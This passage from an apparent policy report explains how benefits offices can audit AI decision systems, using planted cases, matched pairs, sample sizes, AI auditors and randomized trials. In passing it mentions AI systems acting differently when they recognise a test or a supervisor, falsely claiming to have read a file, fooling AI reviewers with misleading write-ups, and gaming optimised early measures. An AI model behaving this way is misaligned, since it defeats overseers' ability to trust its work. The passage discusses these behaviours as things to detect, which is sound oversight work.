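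### Planting cases with known answers

Experts can make a planted case from an old file by changing the names and dates and making the evidence so clear that nobody could reasonably dispute the answer. They then mix it in with real claims. Clerks handle it like the others, so it tests them as well as the AI system.

Planted cases should go through every step of the office's process, from the scanned form to the final letter. Rystrøm and colleagues note that research on the Dutch and Michigan scandals often finds that people paid too much attention to the decision itself and too little to the steps before and after it. A case planted this way can reveal a bad scan or a lost page, which a test of the model alone would not.

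An expert might need a day to write each file, and someone has to stop the office from paying its fictitious applicant. The office also needs new files regularly, since staff and suppliers will learn to recognize the old ones.

Experts can plant only the problems they think of. They also choose how hard the cases are, so the failure rate on planted cases is not the error rate on real ones. A model may also behave differently when it recognises a test. A failure on a planted case is still strong evidence of a problem, but a perfect score is weaker evidence that real claimants get the same care.

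### Comparing files that differ in one detail

For a matched pair, the auditor makes two copies of a file that differ in one detail that should not matter, such as the claimant's name or the position of the specialist's letter. She runs both through the system and compares the decisions. No expert has to decide the claim, because the right answer is the same for both copies. Matched pairs are inexpensive because the auditor mainly has to edit the files and run the model.

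An AI system can give different answers to the same file by chance, so the auditor checks whether the differences mostly favor one version. Suppose she runs 500 pairs, with the specialist's letter early in one copy of the file and late in the other, and the two decisions differ in 24 pairs. If the letter's position made no difference, each version should do better in about half of the 24. If the early version does better in 20 and the late version in 4, position probably matters, because chance would produce a split at least this lopsided in only about one in 650 audits.

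The detail can also be a note that a supervisor will read the decision. If the system reads more of the file when the note is there, neither a poor scan nor a lack of ability would explain the difference.

Like other consistency tests, matched pairs miss any mistake that affects both copies. They also test only the details the auditor thought to vary, and a changed detail that clashes with the rest of the evidence can make the file implausible.

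### Replaying old cases

An office can also run closed cases through the system again, using each file as it stood on the day of the original decision. The most useful cases are those whose right answer has since become clear, for example because a tribunal reversed a refusal on evidence that was already in the file. Amsterdam first tested its fraud model this way.

Replay is especially helpful when a supplier changes the model. The office can run 10,000 old files through both versions and ask experts to read only the ones where the versions disagree. If there are 150 of these, the experts can read them all, but they will not see errors that both versions make.

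The computing costs little, but the office must keep complete files and instructions and have access to the old model, which the supplier may withdraw.

The main danger is treating old decisions as correct. If Australia had tested new systems against Robodebt's decisions, the system that most closely reproduced its income averaging would have scored best. Testing on old cases also provides little evidence of how a system will handle new rules or new kinds of claim.

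### How many cases an audit needs

Let *p* be the share of decisions that are bad and *d* the share of bad decisions that reviewers recognise. The chance that an audit of *n* random cases finds nothing wrong is:

(1 − *p* × *d*)ⁿ

To have a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one bad case, the auditor needs to sample enough cases that the chance of finding none is at most 5 per cent.

| Share of decisions that are bad | Share of bad decisions that reviewers recognise | Random cases needed |
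|---|---|---|
| 1% | All | 299 |
| 1% | Half | 598 |
| 0.1% | All | 2,995 |

As a rule of thumb, the number of cases to check is 3 divided by *p* × *d*. The size of the caseload has little effect on this number. An office that decides only 2,000 claims a year would still need to check 277 of them to match the first row, so auditing is a much heavier burden for a small office than for a national agency.

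Detecting a change in the error rate takes many more cases than finding a single bad one. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a rise from 5 to 7 per cent, an auditor needs about 2,200 cases from before the rise and as many from after it.

Reviewers can also reject good decisions. If 1 per cent of decisions are bad, and reviewers reject all of those but also 3 per cent of the good ones, about three-quarters of the decisions they reject will be good.

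Random sampling works badly when the problem is concentrated in a small group of cases. Suppose a system mishandles 30 per cent of claims with conflicting medical opinions, and those claims make up 2 per cent of the caseload. Only 0.6 per cent of all decisions are bad, and an audit of 299 random cases would miss the problem about one time in six. An audit of 20 random cases from that group would miss it less than one time in a thousand.

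It is hard to know which group to look at. Long files and files with contradictory evidence are sensible places to start, since models take more shortcuts on difficult work. The kinds of case that reviewers seldom open are also worth checking. The auditor still needs some cases from the rest of the caseload, and has to weight each group by its share of the total. Suppose claims with conflicting opinions make up 2 per cent of the caseload, and the auditor finds errors in 6 of 20 of them and in 2 of 200 other claims. The overall error rate is then about 1.6 per cent, whereas combining the two samples without weighting would give 3.6 per cent.

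### Checking payments of food assistance

The United States has audited samples of cases in its main food assistance programme for low-income households, the Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP), since at least the 1980s. States run SNAP under the supervision of the US Department of Agriculture (USDA). According to USDA's *SNAP Payment Error Rate* (2018), states review about 50,000 randomly chosen households a year. Reviewers interview each household and examine its circumstances in detail, so they can find facts missing from the original file. Federal staff then check about 25,000 of these reviews.

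For the 2025 financial year, USDA (2026) reported an error rate of 10.62 per cent, or $10.1 billion in overpayments and underpayments. Few benefits offices check their payments this thoroughly, but for years the check gave misleading results.

In 2013 the reported error rate was 3.2 per cent, the lowest in the programme's history. The USDA Office of Inspector General examined eight states and concluded in 2015 that the true rate was higher. States had drawn their samples at random, but when reviewers found an error, they often looked for ways to remove it, and they did not give the same attention to cases that seemed correct. In one case, a household had received $164 too much. On a consultant's advice, the state averaged the household's child support over a longer period and asked about childcare costs that nobody had reported. This reduced the recorded error to $84.

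Seven of the eight states had hired consultants who taught such methods. Their reported error rates fell by an average of 55 per cent from the year before the hiring to the year after. Wisconsin's fell from 7.38 to 1.11 per cent. USDA officials objected that the inspectors had not considered other causes, but the inspectors found no sign that better training or computer systems explained such sudden drops. States also had a financial motive, because USDA paid bonuses for low error rates and imposed penalties for high ones. Four of the seven received more than $15 million in bonuses soon after hiring a consultant. An expert panel had warned of this conflict of interest in 1987 and recommended that federal staff do all the reviews.

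USDA later found data problems in 42 of 53 state agencies, according to its *SNAP Payment Error Rates*, and could not calculate a national rate for 2015. The first rate it published after the repairs, for 2017, was 6.3 per cent. The earliest of the seven states had hired its consultant in 2004. USDA reminded states of its rules on such practices in 2005 but did not begin investigating this failure in the audit itself until 2014. An office that audits an AI system could avoid the same mistake by checking every sampled case equally closely and choosing auditors who gain nothing from a good result.

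### The refusals that the main figure leaves out

SNAP's payment error rate covers only households that receive benefits. If a state wrongly refuses a family, the rate does not change.

USDA measures refusals separately, and the results are much worse. USDA Food and Nutrition Service's *SNAP Case and Procedural Error Rates* reports that in 2023, states made a mistake in 44.5 per cent of the cases in which they refused, ended or suspended benefits. Many of the mistakes were procedural, such as a late or unclear notice, but in 17 per cent of cases the decision itself was wrong. A figure like this cannot be obtained from Medicare's appeal statistics. USDA Food and Nutrition Service's *Case and Procedural Error Rates (CAPER) Fiscal Year 2024* (2025) lists state results ranging from 7 per cent in South Dakota to 82 per cent in Georgia.

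From October 2027, most states with a payment error rate of 6 per cent or more will have to pay part of the cost of benefits, but they face no comparable penalty for wrongful refusals. Bergh and Rosenbaum (2026), in *New Data Underscore SNAP Cost Shift's Harm to Low-Income Families*, argue that this encourages states to make benefits harder to get. Their employer, the Center on Budget and Policy Priorities, campaigns against the change. In Arizona, which had laid off staff and begun asking for more documents, the number of recipients fell by more than half in ten months. Some of those who lost benefits had probably become ineligible under the new law, but others could not get through by telephone for a required interview.

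A state can do well on both kinds of accuracy. South Dakota had the lowest payment error rate in 2025 and the lowest rate of faulty refusals in 2024. But an AI system tuned to reduce payment errors could do so by discouraging people with complicated circumstances, and the main audit would show an improvement. Neither audit covers people who give up before they apply.

### Checking Medicare claims

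Medicare's audit does include refused claims. CMS's *Improper Payment Measurement in the Medicare Fee-for-Service (FFS) Program* describes a yearly sample of about 37,500 claims, raised to 50,000 for the 2024 report. CMS samples each main type of claim separately. Nurses, doctors and coding specialists check the patients' medical records against Medicare's rules. CMS's *Comprehensive Error Rate Testing (CERT)* gives an improper payment rate of 6.55 per cent, or $28.83 billion, for 2025.

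A claim counts as an error if the clinic does not send the records in time, even if the patient needed the treatment. The reviewers check whether Medicare followed its payment rules, not whether the patient got better. They can sample only claims, so this audit could not find the man in Ohio whose clinic gave up after a refusal.

Before 2003, government inspectors used a sample of about 6,000 claims. That was enough for a national rate but, CMS notes, too small for separate rates for each contractor or type of service. An audit of that size could produce a reassuring national average while one contractor's AI system was failing.

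### Using AI to check AI

Expert time is the main cost of most of these audits, so an office might hand the checking to another AI model, which could read every file. This works best for finding errors. If an AI auditor flags 500 of 10,000 decisions and experts confirm that 100 of them are wrong, the office can help those 100 people, however unreliable the auditor is. But the office still knows little about the other 9,500 decisions. If experts checked 299 of those at random and found no errors, about 95 of the 9,500 could still be wrong.

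Measuring the error rate is harder. Researchers often report an AI judge's verdicts as they stand, according to Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, although the judge's own mistakes distort them. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, proposed a way to combine many AI verdicts with a small number of correct answers. For an office, the calculation would be:

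estimated share of correct decisions = share the AI passes in the large set + (share experts pass − share the AI passes) in the expert sample

Suppose an AI auditor passes 95 per cent of the decisions in a large caseload. Experts decide 300 random cases again and find that 86 per cent of the original decisions were right, whereas the AI had passed 93 per cent of them. The AI's pass rate was 7 points too high on the sample, so subtracting 7 points from 95 per cent gives an estimate of 88 per cent for the whole caseload. This is higher than the experts' 86 per cent because the AI passed a smaller share of the sample than of the whole caseload, which suggests that the sampled decisions were slightly worse than average.

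The method gives a valid margin of error even if the AI auditor is inaccurate, but *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) notes that the AI's verdicts must be independent of the expert sample. They would not be independent if, for example, an office tuned its auditor on the same 300 answers.

How much expert time this saves depends on ρ, the correlation between the AI's verdicts and the experts'. *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2024) shows that the AI's verdicts can make each expert review worth at most 1/(1 − ρ²) reviews without them. With a correlation of 0.5, 300 expert reviews combined with the AI's verdicts are worth at most 400 expert reviews alone. The paper also proves that the gain is at most a factor of two if the auditor is right no more often than the system it checks. In the earlier research it reviews, the gain was rarely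 more than 50 per cent. Larger savings are possible where checking is much easier than doing the work. For example, an AI auditor may detect that a letter misquotes a specialist even if it could not decide the claim reliably.

High agreement with experts is poor evidence that an AI auditor is useful. If 95 per cent of an office's decisions are right, an auditor that approves every decision will agree with the experts 95 per cent of the time and never find an error.

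A weak auditor can penalise improvement. Dorner and colleagues proved this for systems that make yes-or-no decisions. If several systems are each right on every case the auditor gets right, and on some others too, the auditor will rank them in exactly the wrong order, because it counts each additional correct decision as a mistake. An office that upgraded its system but kept its old auditor could see reported errors rise as its decisions got better.

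Corrections for an auditor's errors also go out of date. Suppose an AI auditor passes 95 per cent of right decisions and 60 per cent of wrong ones. If it passes 90 per cent of decisions overall, about 86 per cent of all decisions are right. The supplier then releases a version that writes more persuasive letters, and the auditor starts passing 80 per cent of wrong decisions. If the overall pass rate is still 90 per cent, only about 67 per cent of all decisions are right, but an office that reused the old correction would report 86 per cent.

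Fiedler found an example of this problem with two models that answered biology questions. On a scale where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect, an AI judge scored 0.38 at telling the first model's right answers from its wrong ones, but only 0.09 for the second model. In one comparison, using the same correction for two models made the more accurate one look worse, with high apparent confidence. An office would therefore need experts to check a new sample of cases each time the supplier changes the model.

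The auditor may also share the weaknesses of the system it checks. Dorner and colleagues cite research in which models rated their own output more favourably than that of other models. An auditor built on the same model as the office's system might also favour that system's letters. A misleading write-up can also fool AI reviewers, as Greenblatt saw, so the auditor should work from the original file. More verdicts from the same auditor cannot replace expert answers, because a flawed checker's records cannot reveal the errors it accepts, as Moya and colleagues proved for training.

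### Whether officials are harder to audit

AI systems are in some ways easier to audit than human officials. An auditor can give an AI system the same file a thousand times, change one word, and question the system about every decision, whereas an official would recognise the file the second time. Officials also differ from one another, so each has to be sampled separately. To have a 95 per cent chance of catching a failure that occurs in 1 per cent of a caseworker's cases, an auditor needs 299 of that person's cases, or nearly 30,000 for an office with 100 caseworkers. A single sample of 299 is enough for an AI system that handles all the claims, provided that every claim goes through the same version with the same instructions.

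Consistency is much easier to test in an AI system than in a human caseworker. An auditor might need years of a caseworker's decisions to find out whether she treats foreign names differently, but could test an AI system in an afternoon with matched pairs of cases that differ only in the name.

Being able to rerun and question an AI system helps auditors much less when they need to know whether its decisions are right. An expert needs just as long to establish the correct answer whether a person or a program made the decision, and rerunning a case that the system wrongly refused may only produce the same refusal. Auditors can question the system quickly, but someone still has to check its answers.

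Offices staffed by people also have informal safeguards. Reviewers in three states objected to what the food assistance consultants taught them, and a lawyer in the Dutch benefits department put her concerns in writing. Their superiors did not always listen, but investigators later had witnesses and a memo. An office loses much of this protection if one AI system replaces 100 caseworkers. A fault in the system can also affect every claimant, while a careless caseworker mainly harms the claimants assigned to her.

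The office can use the advantages of auditing an AI only if it can run the exact version that made a decision, with the same instructions and the same file. If the supplier has replaced that version or will not release the instructions, the auditor must have experts decide the cases again, as she would for human officials.

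## Studies that measure outcomes directly

Experts who decide a case again can tell whether the office followed its rules, but not whether the person was better off. Suppose a benefits office asks every recipient to renew once a year and stops paying anyone who does not return the form within 30 days. An AI system writes the reminders, reads the forms and drafts the decisions. A woman who still qualifies misunderstands her reminder, misses the deadline and loses her benefit. An auditor would mark the decision as correct, because the office never received her form. If the system's reminders are more confusing than the ones staff used to write, hundreds of eligible people could lose their benefits this way without changing the audited error rate.

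To detect this, researchers have to compare what happens to people under the AI system with what would have happened without it. Nobody can observe both outcomes for the same person, so the hard part of designing a study is finding a fair comparison group.

### Letting chance decide

In a randomized study, a computer randomly assigns each renewal to the AI system or the usual process. If the study is large, the two groups will be nearly alike, even in ways that no file records, so the AI system is probably the cause of any later difference too big to be luck. Researchers follow everyone, including people who lost the benefit, which avoids the problem of selective labels. They compare the groups as originally assigned, even if staff later took some cases away from the AI system, because staff may have removed the hardest ones.

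Outcomes are also difficult for an AI system to fake. The system can falsely state in a letter that it read the whole file, but it does not write the claimant's wage record or answer the telephone interviewer who calls her six months later. But a difference in outcomes would not show whether misalignment, honest error or a bad instruction caused the harm.

When researchers assign individual cases, the same clerk may handle some with AI drafts and some without. Reading the drafts may change how she treats her other cases, which makes the comparison less reliable. Researchers can instead assign clerks or whole offices, as some tutoring trials assigned whole classes. But cases from the same office tend to be similar, so each extra case adds less information and the study needs more of them.

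### Introducing a system in stages

An agency that cannot install a system everywhere at once can use the rollout to measure the system's effects. In a stepped-wedge trial, people or offices start in a random order, and those still waiting serve as the comparison group. *A Pragmatic Randomized Controlled Trial of Ambient Artificial Intelligence* (Afshar and Baumann, 2026) describes one at the University of Wisconsin's health system, in which 66 clinicians began using an AI note-taker in three waves. Everyone eventually gets the tool, which makes it easier to recruit participants.

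If managers chose the order themselves, researchers can still use a method called difference-in-differences:

effect = (change in offices with the new system) − (change in offices without it)

Suppose that during a recession, enrolment in a benefit rises from 1,000 to 1,020 in a county with the new system and from 1,000 to 1,200 in a county without it. The new system seems to have left the first county with 180 fewer recipients than it would otherwise have had, even though enrolment there rose. This assumes that, without the new system, enrolment would have changed by the same amount in both counties.

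*Certification and Recertification in Welfare Programs* (Wu and Meyer, 2023) applied this method to Indiana, which hired IBM to replace face-to-face help from local caseworkers with websites, call centres and scanned documents. The system reached 59 of the state's 92 counties in three waves between October 2007 and May 2008. The state halted the expansion in January 2009 because the system performed badly. The system took over many of the tasks that offices might now give to a language model, though it did not use one.

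A year after the change, enrolment in the affected counties was lower than it would otherwise have been, by 15 per cent for food assistance, 24 per cent for cash aid to families, and 4 per cent for Medicaid. Much of the gap between programmes arose because some made renewal more burdensome than others. Families on cash aid had to renew every six months, while Medicaid recipients typically renewed once a year. Four years after the state abandoned the system, Medicaid enrolment in those counties was still 2 per cent lower.

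Managers started with smaller counties, which were also poorer and more rural, rather than choosing counties at random. Wu and Meyer therefore checked that food assistance enrolment in the two groups of counties had moved in parallel for 18 years beforehand, and left out the two most populous counties, which had no good match.

Wu and Meyer also linked the records of nearly 3 million recipients to federal tax data to see who had dropped out. At renewal, the system mainly removed needier people, such as those with lower earlier incomes or more disability. At first application, it mainly deterred less needy people, so an average across both stages would have hidden the difference. Some of the people who left may have been ineligible, but Wu and Meyer cite research finding that many people who leave food assistance still qualify and have missed a deadline.

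A benefits office could use the same kind of link to match its decisions to people's later wages, school results or hospital admissions. These records cover people who would never answer a survey, but they miss cash earnings, hunger and money borrowed from relatives. Someone who disappears from a state's wage records may have lost her job or moved to another state.

### Comparing strict and lenient reviewers

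Some offices already assign cases to reviewers more or less at random, and some reviewers are stricter than others, so similar claimants may get different decisions by chance. Researchers can use this as a natural experiment to study the effects of refusal.

Suppose a lenient reviewer approves 80 per cent of claims and a strict one 70 per cent. Two years later, 12 per cent of the lenient reviewer's claimants are behind with the rent, compared with 14 per cent of the strict reviewer's. The effect of approval is the difference in outcomes divided by the difference in approval rates:

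(12% − 14%) ÷ (80% − 70%) = −0.2

Approval reduced the chance of falling behind on rent by 20 percentage points among claimants whose decision depended on which reviewer they got. This estimate does not cover people whom both reviewers would have approved or both would have refused.

*Examiner and Judge Designs in Economics* (Chyn, Frandsen and Leslie, 2025) is a practical guide to the method. Most of the early examples it lists come from criminal justice, where researchers used differences between judges to study how prison sentences affected employment and earnings, or how locking up young people affected their schooling and later offending.

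The calculation is valid only if assignment was close to random and reviewers affect claimants' later lives only through the decision. A strict reviewer who also gives better advice about other sources of help would violate the second condition. Lenient reviewers must also be more likely than strict ones to approve each kind of claimant, at least on average. *Leniency Designs*, by Goldsmith-Pinkham, Hull and Kolesár, provides ways to check the first and third conditions.

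This method measures how much a refusal harms people near the borderline, so an office can use it to judge how much wrongful refusals matter. It cannot show whether an AI system wrongly refuses more of these people than staff did. If one AI system makes every decision, the office has no strict and lenient reviewers to compare, but it could approve a random share of borderline claims and track what happens to both the approved and the refused claimants.

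### A trial of AI in benefit renewals

Suppose a state wants to know whether using an AI system for benefit renewals causes more eligible people to lose their benefits. A computer assigns each person due for renewal to the AI system or to the usual process. The main outcome is wrongful loss, which means that a person's benefit stopped within 90 days of the renewal date even though she still qualified on that date. This includes people who still qualified but missed a deadline, whom an ordinary audit would overlook.

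Payment records show whose benefit stopped. Reviewers contact these people, obtain wage records and other evidence, and work out whether each person was eligible on the renewal date. Two reviewers judge each case separately, without knowing who was in the AI group, and a third settles disagreements. Reapplications can help, since someone the office approves again a month later was probably eligible all along, but they leave out people who gave up.

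People who have lost their income can be hard to reach. Suppose 1,200 of the 8,150 people in the AI group lose their benefit. Reviewers find that 450 of these losses were wrongful, but they cannot reach another 120 people. The rate of wrongful loss is then between 5.5 and 7.0 per cent, and that range is wider than the one-point rise the trial is designed to detect. Tracing those 120 people could be a better use of money than enlarging the trial.

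The researchers also need to check a sample of people whose benefits continued. An AI system that renewed everyone's benefits would not wrongly cut anyone off, but it would pay many people who no longer qualified.

If wrongful loss is *p*₁ under the usual process and *p*₂ under the AI system, the number of people needed in each group is roughly:

n = 7.85 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] ÷ (*p*₂ − *p*₁)²

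The figure 7.85 gives the trial an 80 per cent chance, known as its power, of detecting a rise of that size if there is one. It also keeps the chance of wrongly finding a difference to 5 per cent if the two processes are equally good. To detect a rise from 5 to 6 per cent, the state needs about 8,150 people per group.

If the state assigns whole offices, it has to multiply this number by 1 + (*m* − 1) × ρ, where *m* is the number of cases per office and ρ measures how alike cases in the same office are. With 50 cases per office and a ρ of 0.02, the multiplier is 1.98.

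| What the state assigns | Rise in wrongful loss to detect | People per group | Offices per group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individual renewals | 5% to 6% | 8,150 | – |
| Individual renewals | 5% to 5.5% | 31,200 | – |
| Offices with 50 cases each | 5% to 6% | 16,100 | 320 |
| Offices with 500 cases each | 5% to 6% | 89,500 | 180 |

Taking more cases from each office helps only up to a point. With this ρ, the state would need at least 163 offices per group, no matter how many cases it took from each. A small state does not have that many, so it would have to assign individual renewals or clerks to groups instead of whole offices.

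The value of ρ can also be much higher. *Ambient AI Scribes and Emergency Department Documentation Burden* reports a ρ of 0.39 for the time doctors spent writing notes. The value is high because some doctors are consistently faster than others. With 50 cases per doctor, the multiplier would be about 20. Wrongful loss probably varies less between offices, but the state should estimate ρ from its own records before choosing a sample size.

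### When an early measure stands in for a late one

The renewal trial can finish within months, but the state may care more about whether families are poorer three years later. Medical researchers often face the same problem. Survival takes years to observe, so they measure tumour size after weeks. An early measure used this way is called a surrogate outcome.

*The Surrogate Index* (Athey, Chetty and colleagues, 2025) combines several early measures into a prediction of the late outcome. Researchers first use older data to estimate how much weight to give each early measure when predicting the late outcome. They then measure how a new programme changes each early measure, multiply each change by its weight, and add up the results.

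This works if two assumptions hold in addition to random assignment. The first, surrogacy, is that people with the same early measures and background do equally well later whether or not they were in the programme. The second, comparability, is that the early measures predict the late outcome in the new setting just as they did in the older data. Researchers cannot tell from the data whether either assumption is true unless they have late outcomes from the new programme.

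Athey and colleagues could test the method because a job-training trial in Riverside, California, in the 1980s had followed people for nine years. The programme raised average employment over those nine years by 6.4 percentage points. An index built from the first six quarters of employment, earnings and welfare data, and calibrated on three other Californian sites, gave an estimate of 6.1 points. Simply extrapolating the employment gain from the same six quarters would have given 11.7 points, which was too high because the early gains faded. The index was unreliable with too little data, giving an estimate of only 1.1 points after one quarter.

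An AI system tuned to the early measure can break both assumptions. Suppose that in past years 90 per cent of people who completed their renewal within 30 days were receiving the right amount a year later, compared with 60 per cent of those who took longer. A new AI system raises the share finishing within 30 days from 70 to 80 per cent. The index predicts that the share receiving the right amount after a year will rise from 81 to 84 per cent, because it counts a tenth of people as having moved from a 60 to a 90 per cent chance.

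But suppose the supplier tuned the system for quick completion, and it gets the extra renewals through by no longer asking about changes in income. Only 40 per cent of those people may then be receiving the right amount a year later, and the true effect would be a loss of 2 percentage points. Quick completion would no longer be a sign that the paperwork is in order, because the system skips the question about income.

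Athey and colleagues give a similar example from advertising. Clicks predict purchases when advertisements are informative, but clickbait attracts clicks from people with no interest in the product. Adding a measure such as time spent on the shop's website would reduce the error in predicting purchases. A benefits office could likewise add several early measures and withhold some of them from the supplier.

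Technology companies have tested early measures more often than public agencies. *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) compared predictions from 14 days of data with results after 63 days in 200 experiments at Netflix. The two led to the same statistical conclusion about 95 per cent of the time, but the predictions missed between a fifth and a third of the product changes that the 63-day results would have supported.

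*Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop of 26 experts from 15 online platforms and four universities. The participants largely agreed that an effect seldom changes from good to bad over time. The exceptions are mostly in a few areas, including changes to how platforms judge content quality. For example, Facebook weakened its filters against clickbait and similar material for a random group of users. After a month these users were more active by most measures, but after two years they were less active. The experts concluded that nothing fully replaces a well-run long-term experiment.

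Platforms can run thousands of experiments to learn which early measures to trust, but a benefits office might have one long study or none. If its supplier can see and optimise an early measure, the office would be wise to distrust that measure as much as clicks on Facebook, which clickbait can inflate.

### What recent medical trials measured

Some of the best trials of language models in everyday work have been in medicine. They measured quite different things, and the results were stronger for paperwork than for patient outcomes.

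Penda Health runs clinics in and around Nairobi, where clinical officers with a three-year diploma see most patients. Its tool, AI Consult, reads an officer's notes during the visit and shows a green, yellow or red signal, with advice if something seems wrong. According to OpenAI, whose model the tool uses, an earlier study of 39,849 visits found 16 per cent fewer diagnostic errors and 13 per cent fewer treatment errors when officers had the tool.

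In a later randomised trial, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues also followed the patients (*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*). They assigned 103 clinical officers at 16 clinics to work with or without the tool between April and July 2025. Researchers telephoned patients 3 and 14 days after the visit, without knowing which officers had the tool. Doctors then judged whether treatment had failed, for example because the patient came back with the same symptoms or needed emergency care.

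Experts who reviewed 2,000 visits rated the recorded diagnoses, notes and treatment plans significantly higher in the AI group. But treatment failed for 2.2 per cent of patients in that group and 2.0 per cent in the other. After adjustment for differences between clinics and officers, the estimated effect of AI was about five fewer failures per 1,000 patients, with a plausible range from 13 fewer to one more. A large benefit is therefore unlikely, but a modest one is possible.

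Better notes may have reflected better thinking, and Agweyu and colleagues regard them as evidence of improved care. Officers could also copy the tool's suggestions into their notes, so some of the improvement may have come from text the AI wrote. Either way, a clinic that judged the tool only by the officers' notes would have expected a larger benefit to patients than the trial showed.

Officers also fully followed the advice in only 20 per cent of a sample of 1,000 red alerts, and partly followed it in 57 per cent, although experts rated 92 per cent of the alerts as mostly or definitely safe and appropriate. The experts thought 72 per cent of the officers' decisions about whether to follow the advice were unjustified. If the experts were right, the trial is better evidence about the tool as officers used it than about the quality of its advice.

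The trial was large enough to detect a fall in treatment failure from 2 to 1 per cent, but it could miss smaller gains. It also followed patients for only 14 days. Michigan Public (2026) describes an officer, Njeri, who credits the tool with helping her catch a probable heart defect in an infant she would otherwise have sent home, and a specialist confirmed the defect. A child with an undetected defect might well seem fine after 14 days, so a trial like this could count a visit that missed the defect as a success.

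Trials of AI note-taking have mostly studied doctors rather than patients. In *Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice* (2025), 238 American doctors used one of two products or neither for two months. A Wisconsin trial lasted 24 weeks, according to Rethinking Clinical Trials.

| Trial | Time | Quality | Patients' results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agweyu and colleagues | Median visit of 11 minutes in both groups | Experts rated notes, diagnoses and treatment plans higher with AI | No significant difference in treatment failure within 14 days |
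| *Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice* | One product cut note-writing time by 9.5%; the other made no measurable difference | Doctors reported clinically significant inaccuracies "occasionally" | One mild adverse event; no health outcome among the main measures |
| Afshar and Baumann | About 0.36 hours less documentation a day | Billing codes matched the notes better; an AI judge gave high ratings | No direct measure of patients' health |

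The figure of 0.36 hours comes from Consultant360's *Ambient AI Scribes Linked to Lower Work Exhaustion in Multistate Pragmatic Trial*. Estimated time savings can also depend on how the data are analysed. When Afshar and Baumann excluded the most extreme 3 per cent of observations, the apparent reduction in after-hours work was no longer statistically significant, although the saving in note-writing time remained.

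Doctors in both American trials reported less exhaustion, which is good for them and might indirectly help patients. In interviews, Wisconsin patients described their clinicians as more attentive. But just 20 of the 856 patients invited took part, and patients who liked the tool may have been more willing to talk about it. *Emergency Department-Centered Digital Health Transformation* notes that systematic reviews still call for more evaluation of patient outcomes.

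Neprash and Barnett's study of Medicare approvals has a similar gap because it counted procedures and did not measure patients' health. The tutoring trials measured outcomes better because a school can test every pupil within weeks. Doctors and benefits offices have no equally easy way to test whether they have helped someone.

### Cost, consent and privacy

The AI can be the cheapest part of such a study. Penda's model cost about four US cents per patient, and savings on antibiotics came to about 15 cents, although neither figure includes the full cost of running the tool. To measure outcomes, researchers had to telephone more than 9,000 patients twice and pay doctors to judge the results. They decided against extending the trial to measure hospital admissions and deaths after calculating that this might take more than 100,000 patients.

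In the renewal trial, most of the work would be investigating lost benefits. If 15 per cent of 16,300 people lose their benefits and each investigation takes three hours, the reviewers need about 7,300 hours, or four years of one person's work. Assigning whole offices, with 50 cases each, would double the hours. A national agency could spare the staff for a system that handles millions of renewals, but a single council probably could not.

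Some people will object to experimenting on claimants who cannot afford to lose a payment, especially if there is already good reason to think one process is worse. If nobody knows whether one is worse, introducing the AI system everywhere is also an experiment, but without a comparison group and perhaps without an end date. The state can reduce the risk by letting the system approve renewals alone while a person investigates every proposed refusal, though the trial would then test only that safer arrangement. An independent board should be able to stop the trial early. Penda's board reviewed safety after the first 1,000 patients.

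Researchers who discover that a claimant wrongly lost a benefit must also get it restored. The study then can't measure the full harm of leaving the mistake uncorrected, so its main outcome has to be the wrongful loss itself.

Requiring consent can exclude the people most at risk. Penda's researchers obtained written consent and excluded patients who could not give it because of impaired mental capacity, and those unwilling or unable to take follow-up calls. In a benefits trial, people in similar situations might be the most likely to miss a renewal. An ethics board might let a state include them through existing records without individual consent, with strict limits on how researchers use the data.

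Linking welfare, tax and health records creates a file that could do serious damage if it leaked. Wu and Meyer worked with restricted data in which codes replaced Social Security numbers, and officials checked their results before publication. Penda's clinic software removed names and contact details before sending notes to the model. These protections reduce the danger, but a rare illness or an unusual family can still identify someone.

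### When the model changes before the study ends

Penda's trial tested a version of GPT-4o from May 2025, and *Nature Medicine* published the results in the summer of 2026. Agweyu and colleagues describe them as a "temporal benchmark" rather than a fixed estimate of what such tools can do. The Wisconsin researchers could not be sure they were testing the same product throughout, because the supplier could update it without telling them.

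They dealt with this by comparing the tool's users with other clinicians over rolling two-week periods and investigating sudden changes in writing time or use. *A Novel Playbook for Pragmatic Trial Operations* (2025) shows why such monitoring should cover the whole process. Before the trial began, a change to a note template cut the accuracy of diagnosis codes from 79 to 35 per cent. Accuracy recovered after the team redesigned the template and trained users.

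A benefits office could also permanently keep a small random share of renewals outside the AI system, so that each new version would have a comparison group from the same months. If the office held back 5 per cent, it would need about 4,000 renewals without AI and 75,000 with it to detect a rise in wrongful loss from 5 to 6 per cent. A large state could process that many within a year, but each version might handle too few if the supplier replaced the model every three months.

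Some findings do not depend on the model. If losing a benefit pushes many families into debt, it will do so whichever version of the model made the mistake. In Indiana, needier people dropped out at renewal, which is a good reason to watch renewals under any new system. The office can also reuse its estimates of ρ, its methods for tracing claimants and its rules for judging wrongful loss.

The size of an AI system's effect is much less likely to carry over to its successor. A trial that found no harm from one version is weak evidence about a successor that writes different letters or skips different evidence, and a harmful version may have a safe successor. The link between early and late measures also needs to be rechecked, especially if the supplier has since trained its model on the early measure.

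Replaying old cases can help the office decide whether it needs a new trial. If the two versions reach the same decision on 99.5 per cent of a large random set of past renewals, the differing decisions can change the rate of wrongful loss by at most half a percentage point in similar cases. Replay cannot show how claimants would respond to a differently worded reminder, so if the new version writes its own reminders, the office would have to send them to a random group and count how many eligible people return the form.

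## What laws and contracts require agencies to check

The main laws and rules on government AI do not require a benefits office to run such a trial, or even to have experts re-decide a sample of cases. They mostly require documents, such as a description of the system and its risks. Some of these laws and rules mention outcomes, but none specifies how an office must measure them.

| Rules | Who must act | Who sees the result | Closest they come to outcomes |
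|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Public bodies, private providers of public services, and suppliers | Regulators, and the public in summary | Suppliers must collect data on performance after the sale |
| US memorandum M-25-21 | Federal agencies outside the intelligence services | Agency officials and the White House budget office; the public sees an inventory and summaries of waivers | Tests before launch must reflect expected real-world outcomes |
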